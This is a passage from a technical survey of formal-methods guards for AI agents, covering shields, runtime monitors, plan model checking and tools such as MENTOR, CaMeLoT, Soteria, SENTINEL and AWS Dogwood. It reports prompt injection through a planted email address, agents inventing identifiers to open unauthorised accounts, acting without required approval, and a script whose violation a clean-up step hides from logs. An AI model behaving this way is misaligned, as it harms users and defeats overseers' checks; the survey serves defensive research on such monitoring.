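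| reef | leave | shipping lane, which breaks the second rule |

No action at the dock, bay, bend or channel breaks a rule, so software that tests only the next step lets the robot travel from the dock through the bend and the channel to the reef, where it has no legal action.

Detecting this trap requires the map as well as the automaton for the two rules. When the robot is in the reef, the automaton could still accept a next step with neither coral nor shipping lane, but the map shows that no such step is available.

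Agent-C and the Safety Chip check, roughly, whether some continuation keeps the rules. Even with the map, this check is not enough. At the bend, such a continuation exists because the robot can return to the dock in calm water, but the robot does not control the current.

To find the places from which the robot can always keep the rules, start with all five and remove the losing ones. A place stays in the set only if it has at least one legal action whose every possible outcome is also in the set. In symbols, W₀ contains all the places, and

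Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some legal action at s has all its outcomes in Wₖ}.

| Round | Places in the set | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dock, bay, bend, channel, reef | reef | Both actions break a rule |
| 2 | dock, bay, bend, channel | channel | The only action leads to the reef |
| 3 | dock, bay, bend | bend | Either action can end in the channel |
| 4 | dock, bay | none | The robot can move between them forever |

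The shield allows an action if all its outcomes stay in the final set. It therefore blocks only the trip from the dock to the bend, which comes three moves before the move that would break a rule. If the computation had also removed the dock, no shield could have guaranteed that the robot would follow the rules from there, and someone would have had to change the rules or the robot's surroundings.

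Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the computation always ends. Computer scientists call the problem a safety game, in which the agent chooses actions and the environment chooses outcomes. For a tool-calling agent, the outcomes are the replies a tool can give.

Each state of the game normally combines a state of the environment with a state of the automaton. The reef example is simple because the robot's location determines both. For LTL in general, solving the game can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

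### Shielding and its model of the environment

The idea of overriding a controller's unsafe actions is older than machine learning. In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez trace it to supervisory control, a branch of engineering in which a supervisor disables actions that lead to forbidden states. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice. The shield also works during training, when a learner might otherwise have to break a rule many times to discover the penalty.

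Alshiekh and colleagues assume a finite model of the environment that lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. The model can omit anything irrelevant to the rules, so it can be much simpler than one used for planning. However, it must include every relevant outcome that can happen. If the reef map omitted strong currents, the computation would keep the bend, and the robot could drift into the channel despite its shield. If the map included currents that never occur, the shield would keep the robot away from a harmless place. A designer who knows the probabilities can instead block only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

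SafeTap applies shielding to a simulated four-legged robot that takes orders in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turns each order into a 17-bit code for gait, speed, turning and posture. A 20-bit code describes the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances. One rule limits the robot's speed on slippery ground:

G(slippery → speed ≤ 3).

If an order would break a rule, the shield substitutes a permitted action, and a language model explains the change. Rodríguez and Sánchez use a shield instead of computing a complete controller because a finite model of terrain and leg contact would be too crude or too large.

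The tests covered four versions of the robot in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. Without the shield, the robots broke rules 495 times when a person gave the orders and 560 times when an automatic planner did. With the shield, they broke none. As with the Safety Chip, the design almost guarantees that there will be no violations.

In a separate test with odd orders such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo", the shield reduced the robot's average speed from 10.95 to 7.08. The planner repeated unsafe proposals 59% less often when it received explanations of earlier corrections. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step. Rodríguez and Sánchez also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated an order in 3.58 milliseconds on average. That seems far too short for a model of that size, so the total response time on a real robot would probably be much longer.

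### MENTOR: blocking with directions

A language model that is told only that an action is forbidden may not find a permitted one. MENTOR, which Anand and colleagues released in October 2026, also points to a call that would help.

In the main example, a company manual sets three rules for business trips. The agent must check the distance before any booking, must not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason.

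MENTOR translates the manual into LTL. For each route, it uses these formulas:

- ¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance
- G(short → G ¬book_flight), where "short" means that the tool reported less than 500 km
- F(train_ok ∨ flight_ok), where the last two propositions mean that the tool confirmed a booking

The software tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. The rule about business class concerns the argument of a call. Because that argument can be any text or number, MENTOR passes such rules to the Z3 solver.

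Three language-model agents prepare the formulas. The first translates the manual into formulas. The second writes example runs and marks each as compliant or not, and a program compares these marks with the results of evaluating the formulas on the same runs. The third settles disagreements by consulting the manual. This resembles the manager's test with example runs, except that a model judges the runs, so the test would miss any misreading that the agents share.

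#### Solving the game and guiding the agent

MENTOR then builds a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses the replies. At each of the agent's turns, MENTOR marks a tool as unsafe if calling it would break a requirement immediately or make a later breach unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps to meet an open obligation. The agent may use any safe tool, including one that makes no progress.

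Ending the run also counts as a call, named "done". Because MENTOR uses finite traces, "done" is unsafe while any obligation remains open.

For the trip to Chicago, a run could go as follows:

1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, cites the rule and suggests a distance check.
2. The agent checks the distance, and the tool reports 700 km.
3. The agent tries to book a business-class flight. A flight is now allowed, but the argument is not, so MENTOR suggests the same call with economy class.
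4. The agent books the economy flight, the tool confirms it, and MENTOR accepts "done".

Anand and colleagues deliver this guidance in two ways. The prompt shield adds text to the tool's output. The token shield also changes the model's probabilities for the next token of a tool call. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token can lead only to unsafe calls. If a token begins a progressing call, the shield adds 0.5 × b to its probability, where b starts at 1 and grows while the agent ignores the call. The shield then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

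For example, suppose a token for the distance check has a probability of 10% and the shield masks nothing. The boost raises the token's weight to 0.6 out of a total of 1.5, or 40%. If b grows to 2 and the model's own probabilities stay the same, the weight is 1.1 out of 2, or 55%.

#### Results on three benchmarks

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on eight domains: four from MANTRA, a benchmark by mostly the same researchers, two from SOP-Bench, and two from AgentOrca. AgentOrca, also called SOPBench, is the benchmark Xiao and colleagues used to test ContrAgent. It is unrelated to SOP-Bench.

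MENTOR was compared on MANTRA with three other guards: DynaGuard, a language-model judge; Progent, in which a model writes and updates constraints on tool calls; and AgentSpec. The table shows the share of single runs that passed with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

| MANTRA domain | No guard | DynaGuard | Progent | AgentSpec | MENTOR, prompt | MENTOR, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 34% | 66% | 71% | 80% | 70% |
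| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48% | 47% | 45% | 54% | 78% | 68% |
| τ²-retail | 31% | 31% | 33% | 47% | 53% | 57% |
| τ²-airline | 46% | 37% | 45% | 51% | 75% | 70% |

MENTOR did not win everywhere. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, AgentSpec was slightly ahead in Operations and τ²-retail.

The main measure counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five runs. By this measure, the prompt shield also helped two proprietary models on MANTRA.

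| MANTRA domain | GPT-5.4 mini, no guard | GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, no guard | Claude Haiku 4.5, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The gains on AgentOrca were larger. With the prompt shield, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 37% to 80% in the bank domain and from 23% to 92% in healthcare. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0% in both domains to 76% in bank and 85% in healthcare.

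Anand and colleagues conclude that MENTOR makes small open models outperform unguarded proprietary ones, but the evidence is uneven. In their comparison of labelling models, Qwen3-8B with the prompt shield had a clear lead over unguarded Claude Haiku 4.5 in only one of the four MANTRA domains, Sneaky Sasquatch, where it passed 77% of tasks against 58%. In the other three it passed 64%, 26% and 57%, against 64%, 23% and 55%, and these differences are smaller than the standard errors of six to eight points.

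#### Where MENTOR fails

Weak models may not follow the prompt shield's advice. In one task, Llama had to check an inventory before giving food to a patient. MENTOR blocked the call to give food and suggested checking the inventory, but Llama repeated the blocked call and never treated the patient. With the token shield, it succeeded. Across the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, Llama passed all five runs in 9% of tasks with the prompt shield and 42% with the token shield. But the token shield can make runs longer. On τ²-airline, Llama proposed 28 calls per task with the token shield and about six with the prompt shield.

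Labelling errors can make a guarded agent worse than an unguarded one. A language model labels the user's request and any free-text output from tools. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, a guarded Qwen3-8B agent passed all three runs in 80% of Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. With untuned open-weight models as labellers, it passed all three in only 2% to 7%. Without a guard, Qwen3-8B passed all five runs, a stricter test, in at least a third of these tasks. With a small labeller trained on GPT-4.1's labels, the guarded agent passed all three runs in 68%.

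Results also depend on which model translates the manual into rules. In Operations, Qwen3-8B passed all three runs on 64% of tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but on only 34% with rules written by a Claude Sonnet model.

MENTOR normally refuses "done" while obligations remain open, but on MANTRA it accepts "done" after 25 tool calls so that a stuck agent can finish. MENTOR also cannot check what an agent writes to a person, which rules it out for agents that must talk to customers.

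The tests also exposed a flaw in SOP-Bench, whose scorer ignores the arguments of tool calls. In 68% of the patient-intake runs scored as successful, unguarded Qwen3-8B registered a patient with details that did not match the earlier lookups. Anand and colleagues therefore left SOP-Bench out of their main results.

### Whether safe steps make safe tasks

An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule that only forbids actions. Blocking bad steps is therefore not enough to complete a task; the agent must also find good ones.

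Dantas and colleagues cite a τ-bench experiment from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two open-weight models over 2,970 runs. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. In the guarded version, the same language model planned, acted and checked its own actions against the written policy, without using LTL.

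| Model and domain | Completed, unguarded | Completed safely, unguarded | Completed, guarded | Completed safely, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The unguarded agents completed tasks safely no more often, so blocking did not cause the low rate of safe completion. These models rarely completed a task at all, and nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes broke the policy.

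Most violations were invented identifiers. In one retail task, the user hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted these details, and the agent completed the task on an account it had no right to open. GPT-OSS-20B invented an identifier in 93.7% of its retail runs.

That figure is hard to reconcile with a checker that stops 94% of forbidden calls. Sah and colleagues describe the 94% as a share of actions in one place and a share of runs in another. Either way, it probably leaves out many invented identifiers, which the checking model often failed to notice. They propose a coded check that every identifier in a call came from an earlier tool result. Allowing for identifiers that the user supplies, the rule in past-time logic is

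for every identifier i: G(use(i) → O given(i)).

The experiment therefore shows that a weak model is a poor guard for itself, but it gives little evidence about formulas that software checks against a log. The guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The guard also let the third rejected proposal through, although fewer than 1.5% of guarded runs reached that point.

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, gives another example of a guard with little effect on task completion. The agent completed 62.2% of its risky tasks safely with or without the guard, while unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3% with it. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another, but it stopped a third run that would have succeeded.

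In other tests, Agent-C raised task completion slightly for strong models and substantially for weaker ones, and MENTOR raised it in most settings. One likely reason is that a forbidden change often ruins the task as well, so blocking it leaves the agent a chance to choose the right action. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that each additional deviation in an action that changes the environment reduced the odds of success on τ-bench by up to 92% for airline tasks and 96% for retail. A 92% reduction in the odds would lower a 50% chance of success to about 7%.

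Guidance seems to be another reason. On the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and five runs ended without a flight. DynaGuard once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups. The comparison with AgentSpec is informative because the same automated process wrote both systems' rules, but it does not fully isolate the effect of guidance because AgentSpec also used simpler keyword-based labels.

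*CaMeLoT* describes an agent that investigates a security alert at length and then tries to isolate a computer without the required approval. A guard that checks only the current call blocks the agent at the last step, after the investigation has used time and tokens. MENTOR's reminders can reduce this waste by telling the agent earlier that it needs approval, but only if the formula makes approval an obligation from the start.

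### Temporal policies at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, now sells this kind of enforcement. Its *Temporal policies* documentation describes a feature of the AgentCore platform that permits or forbids a tool call according to what the agent did earlier in the session. The feature is available in 16 of the 19 AWS regions listed there, which shows that AWS considers it ready for customers. The documentation does not include the number of customers using it.

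Developers write the policies in Dogwood, a language that AWS released as open source in August 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), its core is a subset of metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits and variables to the operators of LTL. In one example, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same number of the same stock within the past hour. In the notation used for the login rule, this is

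G(sell(s, n) → O approved(s, n)),

with O limited to the last hour. Amazon's product therefore uses conditional rules with past-time consequences. Rules about what must eventually happen are only on the roadmap.

Dogwood can also count events and add up amounts, which plain LTL cannot do. Parallel tool calls make limits on these totals easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 and requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a policy that adds up requests blocks the third. The share-sale policy, by contrast, has to check that approval was given, not just requested.

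The service has other limits. The caller supplies the session identifier, so starting a new session resets every count. Each policy can contain at most three temporal operators and cover at most the previous 24 hours. When a developer adds or changes a temporal policy, AWS invalidates the active sessions so that the software never applies new rules to an old history.

Cedar, the simpler policy language on which AWS built Dogwood, has tools that can analyse a set of policies mathematically before anyone uses it, but these tools do not support temporal conditions. A developer can instead run a new temporal policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, and see which calls it would have blocked.

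## Checking plans, sampled runs and trained policies in advance

A shield checks each action as the agent proposes it. Software can also look for violations before the agent acts. It can examine a plan the agent has written, a set of test runs, or the trained policy together with a model of its environment, and a pass means something different in each case.

| What the software checks | What a pass means | How the agent could still break the rule |
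|---|---|---|
| A written plan | Every path through the model of the plan satisfies the rule | It departs from the plan, or a tool does something the model leaves out |
| A set of sampled runs | Those runs satisfied the rule | It acts differently in another run |
| A policy with a model of its environment | Every run the policy can produce in that model satisfies the rule | The real environment does something the model excludes |

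Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite list of actions, so checking one only requires evaluating the formula on a single trace. But many agents write plans with branches and loops. One such plan can produce a huge number of different runs, and model checking covers all of them.

### How a model checker finds a counterexample

A model checker takes a formula and a model with finitely many states, and searches the model for a run that breaks the formula. Suppose the customer-service agent writes this plan:

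1. Open a ticket.
2. Ask the customer for the order number, and repeat this step until the customer gives a valid one.
3. Close the ticket.

The model has four states, with the labels {open}, {ask}, {closed} and {done}. From the "ask" state, the plan can return to "ask" or go on to "closed". The "done" state leads only to itself, which makes every run endless.

The rule is G(open → F closed). A run breaks it exactly when the run satisfies the negation,

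F(open ∧ G ¬closed),

which means that the agent opens a ticket at some step and closes none at that step or later. The model checker builds a Büchi automaton for this negated formula. The automaton starts in "searching". At a step where open is true and closed is false, it may either stay there or move to "unclosed". In "unclosed" it can read any step without a closing, but it has no move for a step with one. It accepts a run if it can remain in "unclosed" forever.

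The model checker then explores the plan and the automaton together, as pairs of states.

| Plan | Automaton | Label | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | searching | {open} | ask + searching, ask + unclosed |
| ask | unclosed | {ask} | ask + unclosed, closed + unclosed |
| closed | unclosed | {closed} | none |

The pair "ask + unclosed" leads back to itself, so the automaton can stay in "unclosed" forever. This gives the counterexample {open} {ask} {ask} {ask} …, in which the customer never supplies a valid number. Computer scientists call a finite path into a loop a "lasso". For a safety rule, a finite path to the violation is enough for a counterexample.

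If the search finds no such loop, no run satisfies the negation, so every run of the plan satisfies the rule. A runtime monitor cannot decide this rule, but a model checker can, because the model contains every possible continuation.

Suppose the agent changes the plan to ask at most three times and then close the ticket anyway. The rule now holds, but the model shows this only if it has a separate state for each attempt. Merging the three attempts into one "ask" state would bring the endless run back into the model, although the plan could never produce it.

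### Rules about what remains possible

CaMeLoT and SENTINEL, both described below, use rules written in computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic. In CTL, every temporal operator follows an A, meaning "on every run from here", or an E, meaning "on some run from here". The ticket rule becomes AG(open → AF closed). A plan satisfies this formula exactly when all its runs satisfy the LTL version.

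The E operators add something new. In one example in *CaMeLoT*, a user asks a banking agent to check recent transactions and to change the password if any of them looks suspicious. The LTL formula G(check → F change_password) is too strong, because it requires a new password even when nothing is wrong. The CTL formula

AG(check → EF change_password)

requires only that changing the password remain possible after the check. LTL cannot express this, because a run in which the agent leaves the password alone does not show whether the agent could have changed it.

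### CaMeLoT: checking a program before it runs

CaMeLoT, released in September 2026, extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads). In CaMeL, one language model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python and never sees untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from that text. CaMeL checks each tool call just before it runs, and CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before the first call.

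CaMeLoT uses ordinary code to translate the program into a finite-state model. Tool calls become states, and "if" statements and loops become branch points. State labels record which tool the program calls, which tools it has called before, and whether each argument comes from a trusted source. An existing model checker, nuXmv, then checks the model against the rules.

For example, a program reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the second model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. An attacker could have posted a false address in the channel. The rule

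AG(call_send_direct_message → recipient_trusted)

fails, and nuXmv returns the path that leads to the untrusted recipient. CaMeLoT describes this path in English and asks the first model to repair the program. The cycle repeats until the program passes or the system runs out of attempts.

CaMeLoT's plan is already a program, which helps because the translator can work from the same program that the agent will run. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a language model instead translates a plan from English into both a finite-state model and LTL formulas. If the language model leaves a branch out of the finite-state model, the model checker can pass a plan that breaks the rule.

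#### Why some safe plans fail

CaMeLoT's model leaves out the conditions on branches and loops. At an "if", the model can go either way, and at a loop it can always start another round or leave. The model therefore contains every path the program can take, along with some that it cannot, and this produces false alarms of several kinds:

- A program confirms which computer is affected if the alert is severe, and later isolates that computer if the alert is severe. The model includes a run that skips the first step and takes the second.
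- A program confirms each computer on a list of one and then isolates it. The model includes a run that leaves the loop before the first round.
- A program closes its ticket after a loop over ten messages. The model includes a run that never leaves the loop, as in the ticket example.

A developer can remove the third kind by telling the model checker to ignore runs that loop forever, but removing the first two requires a more detailed model.

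For rules that use only A, the extra runs can cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation. For rules with E, they can hide a violation but cannot cause false alarms. For example, the model may contain a path to change_password that depends on a condition that is never true, so the rule could pass although the program can never change the password.

#### What the tests found

The first test measured how much of CaMeL's protection an advance check can reproduce. CTL rules fully covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six depend on information available only during the run, such as who can read a shared file.

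The researchers then ran both systems on 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, with Claude Haiku 4.5 (a 2025 model) as the planner. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed plans that did not do what the user wanted. On the other 75, they agreed on 59, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeLoT alone allowed nine, most of which CaMeL blocked using runtime information. CaMeL alone allowed seven.

Those seven, out of the 49 successful plans that CaMeL allowed, are probably false alarms by CaMeLoT. The researchers had turned off repair for policy violations in this test, so some of them might have passed on a second attempt.

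For the second test, the researchers wrote seven rules for an agent that investigates security alerts, along with a safe plan and seven unsafe variants of it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The gap is unsurprising because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot express. The safe plan is a plain list of eight tool calls, so the test provides little evidence about how CaMeLoT handles programs with branches and loops.

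CaMeLoT also caught all four plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in response to careless requests, such as a request to skip the approval because time was short. One of the four counted as unsafe because it never isolated the computer, on the assumption that the alert was a false alarm, but this is a mistake only if the alert was real.

A plan can satisfy every security rule and still ignore the user's request, so CaMeLoT can derive extra rules from the request. In 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, it identified exactly the tools with side effects that the task required. In 20 other cases that the researchers set up by hand, the derived rules accepted every correct plan and rejected every incorrect one.

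### Soteria: when the agent departs from its plan

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of plan checking: models that ignore conditions and agents that do not follow their plans.

In their main example, an agent plans to cancel a flight reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked it, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. The airline also requires the agent to check first that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip:

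for every reservation r: G(cancel(r) → O not_flown(r)).

The plan never makes this check, so Soteria rejects it and asks the planner to repair it.

Soteria uses Dafny, a program verifier that proves logical statements about data instead of exploring a list of states. For each step of the plan, it tracks what must be true for the agent to have reached that step. At the cancellation step, for instance, one such fact is that the booking is at most 24 hours old. This lets it rule out impossible combinations of branches, such as the one behind the first false alarm in the list above. It also checks that every call meets the tool's stated requirements and that the plan can never get stuck.

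The proof covers the plan, but a language model carries it out and may choose a different tool at any step, so Soteria also checks each tool call at runtime. After blocking a call, it points the agent to the remaining steps of the plan. If the planner runs out of attempts before producing a fully verified plan, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and relies on the runtime check for the rest.

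On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four language models, every run obeyed the rules, compared with at most 93% of runs for the other methods. Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. As with Agent-C, the runtime check almost guarantees that runs obey the rules. The gain in task success is more informative, but some of it may come from giving the agent a clear list of steps, which could help even without a proof.

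### SENTINEL: from formula to plan to action

*SENTINEL* (in its version of February 2026) tests household agents at three levels, to find out where they go wrong:

1. The language model translates safety requirements from English into LTL. Software tests whether each formula is equivalent to a reference formula.
2. The model writes a plan as a list of intermediate goals, and software evaluates the LTL rules on that list.
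3. The agent acts in a simulated home. Software merges its runs into a tree and checks the rules in CTL.

The rules come from templates for kinds of objects. For example, a database tags stoves and washing machines as dangerous appliances, and a template requires any dangerous appliance that is on to be turned off eventually. Software then creates one rule for each dangerous appliance in the scene. The rules apply whatever the agent's goal.

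The first two levels used 91 long tasks in the VirtualHome simulator. The third used 211 scenes in AI2-THOR, a simulator with more detailed physics. The table shows results for language models that worked from text alone, all from 2025.

| Model | Formula equivalent to the reference | Plan successful and safe | Run successful and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 67.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
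| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |

The tasks differ, so the fall from the third column to the fourth does not measure how often a safe plan leads to an unsafe run. The models' ranking is more informative. Models that translated the rules better also wrote safer plans, but GPT-5, the weakest of the four at both, did best when it had to act.

GPT-5's translations matched the reference formulas for 99.3% of the rules about order, such as "turn it off eventually", but only 36.7% of the rules about forbidden states. Many of the rules about forbidden states are conditional, such as "when the fire source is on, do not place it next to anything flammable". Some of the mismatched translations may be reasonable readings. For example, "Do not put unwashed food in the cooker" could forbid only the act of putting the food in, whereas the reference formula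 forbids unwashed food from being in the cooker at all.

Putting the LTL rules in the prompt improved the plans of all four models. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of successful and safe plans rose from 76.4% without rules to 84.6% with the LTL rules and 83.7% with the same rules in English. In the simulated home, the LTL rules raised GPT-5's rate of successful and safe runs from 22.9% to 30.8% but lowered the rate for the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 19.6% to 11.1% because it completed fewer tasks and was hardly any safer.

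#### What the plan leaves out

Many violations came from physical details that do not appear in a plan. In 20 tasks, the agent had to carry a lit candle to a shelf or counter without bringing it within half a metre of anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 attempts was both successful and safe. In one attempt, the navigation software steered the robot past a towel because it did not account for fire. In another task, the robot opened a cupboard while holding a wine bottle and caused a collision. Opening the cupboard first might not have helped, because the open door could have blocked the way to the bottle.

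Length mattered too. GPT-5's runs were successful and safe in 51.4% of short tasks but only 3.7% of long ones.

Agents that received camera images did better overall. GPT-5's rate rose from 30.8% to 42.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 15.2% to 28.8%. SENTINEL suggests that images help a model notice hazards. However, the agents with images chose one action at a time and saw the result of each, while the text-only agents had to commit to a whole sequence in advance. That difference could explain some of the improvement.

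### How much a set of clean runs proves

SENTINEL samples five runs per task, so it can miss violations that would occur in other runs. Any violation it finds did happen in the simulator, whereas a counterexample from CaMeLoT may be a path that the program can never take.

An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of its runs has a 59% chance of completing five test runs without breaking it, and an agent that breaks it in 45% of its runs still has a 5% chance. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent runs without a violation, and the result applies only to situations like those in the test.

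Merging the runs into a tree doesn't change this. SENTINEL uses only the A operators, so for rules such as the one about stoves, the tree gives the same verdict as checking each run separately. Using the tree is much faster because the software checks the shared beginnings of runs only once. Checking 100 runs took 0.82 seconds with the tree and 18 seconds separately. SENTINEL doesn't check every possible state of the simulated home because the number of states grows exponentially and images are hard to describe in logic.

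A model checker can also examine a single recorded run. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the log of a run into a model with exactly one path, which follows the recorded events and then repeats the last state forever. nuXmv checks this model, but a pass applies only to that run.

The contents of the log matter as much as the formula. In one example from Fu and colleagues, an agent editing a document runs a script called audit.py, which secretly creates a forbidden directory. A later clean-up step deletes the directory, so neither the agent's log nor the final state of the computer shows the violation. Fu and colleagues detect it by also recording, after each event, every fact about the computer that is used in the formulas.

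### Proofs about a trained network

If a network is small enough, software can check the policy itself. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) does this for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The atomic propositions are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the pole leans by at most 9 degrees". A proof covers everything the environment could do within the model, even if the environment is unpredictable.

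If a formula looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, an algorithm can always decide whether the system satisfies it. Hosseini and colleagues use two methods. The faster one calculates a range of possible values for each quantity and carries these ranges forward step by step. Take a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a memory z that starts at 0. At each step,

z_new = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + z_old), where y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = x₁ + x₂.

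Taken separately, y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1 and z could grow by up to 1 per step. These bounds prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but they cannot prove it after three. In fact, y₁ can never exceed y₂, because both depend on the same inputs, so z stays at 0 forever. The second method keeps track of these connections by writing all the steps as one optimisation problem. It gives exact answers but takes much longer.

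Without a limit on time, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. Hosseini and colleagues' software therefore sometimes answers "unknown". It uses a different approach for each kind of rule:

- To prove G φ, it looks for an invariant that guarantees φ.
- To prove F φ, it tries to show that every run reaches φ within a fixed number of steps.
- To disprove F φ, it looks for a lasso that never reaches φ. The run must return to exactly the same state, including the network's memory.

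In the Cart Pole test, a network pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The rule required the pole to stay within a given angle and the cart to stay near the centre forever. A network with two layers of 16 recurrent units satisfied the rule for all four angles tested, and each proof took 5 to 12 seconds. A network with a single layer of 16 units broke the rule every time. With a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks reached the 10,000-second time limit, so the number of units alone does not determine how long a proof takes.

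"Eventually" rules, such as requiring a pendulum to swing upright at some point, were harder to check. Two of the three networks had a single layer. The third had two layers of ten units, and three of its four checks timed out.

The largest network in the tests had two layers of 32 units and controlled a simulated lunar lander. Checking its angle ten steps ahead took between 396 and 553 seconds, about a quarter to a third of the time an earlier method needed. In another test, with several agents, the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. Large language models have billions of parameters, so this approach is far from able to prove anything about them. For agents that use such models, developers have to check the plans and actions instead.

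### Where the model differs from the world

The proof that the pole stays up forever applies to a simplified cart. The simulator's equations contain trigonometric functions, which the method cannot handle directly, so Hosseini and colleagues replaced them with approximations made of straight-line pieces. The proof carries over to the original equations only if the model also allows for the approximation error. Those equations also assume a frictionless track, and a proof about a real cart would have to cover friction and sensor errors.

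SENTINEL likewise states that its results do not guarantee safety in a real home, where robots misperceive objects and do not move exactly as commanded. Passing in the simulator is still a useful minimum standard, since an agent that carries candles past towels in simulation should not be trusted with real candles.

Software agents have fewer problems with perception, but their tools can do things that the model of the plan leaves out. A plan that runs audit.py would pass a rule against creating the forbidden directory, because the model contains only the call to the script. Soteria checks each tool's result against the tool's specification and stops the run if they disagree, since the proof about the plan then no longer holds. This check would catch a wrong result, but it would miss the audit script's violation if the script returned a normal-looking report, because the only sign of the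 violation is the directory, which the clean-up step later deletes.

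## Training an agent to follow any formula

In the strongest sense of "task-agnostic", a single policy accepts any formula as its instruction, including formulas not used in training. Researchers train such policies by reinforcement learning.

### Pairing the environment with the automaton

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the best action depends only on the current state of the environment. Temporal formulas break this assumption. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a blue room on the left and a green room on the right. It must visit blue and later green, and must stay out of green until it has visited blue:

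¬green U (blue ∧ F green).

The robot has to turn left the first time it is in the corridor and right the second time, but a policy whose only input is the robot's location treats both visits the same way. A robot that always turns left never reaches green, and one that always turns right breaks the formula at once. Choosing at random is a poor compromise because a policy that turns left nine times out of ten satisfies the formula in 90% of runs but needs ten tries on average to turn right after visiting blue.

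The formula's automaton supplies the missing memory. It has four states: "blue next", "green next", "done" and "broken". The training software updates the automaton's state whenever the robot enters a new place, and pairs that state with the robot's location.

| Location and automaton state | After turning left | After turning right |
|---|---|---|
| corridor, blue next | blue room, green next | green room, broken |
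| corridor, green next | blue room, green next | green room, done |

From the blue room, the robot can only return to the corridor, and the automaton stays in "green next". Three locations and four automaton states make 12 pairs, but only five can occur if the run ends at "done" or "broken". The best action now depends only on the current pair, so an ordinary learning algorithm can find it from a reward of 1 for reaching "done".

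Each state of this product is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. An action moves s to s′ according to the environment's transition probabilities, and the automaton moves from q to δ(q, L(s′)), where L is the labelling function and δ is the automaton's transition function. As Jackermeier and Abate point out in *DeepLTL* (2024), the software doesn't have to build the whole product, because it can keep track of the current q.

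For endless tasks, the agent earns a reward each time the automaton visits an accepting state. No finite part of a run can prove that the agent will "reach green and stay there forever", written F G green, so the automaton gives the agent an extra action for this task. The action changes nothing in the environment but commits the agent to staying in green, and any later step outside green counts as failure.

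### DeepLTL: labels to reach and labels to avoid

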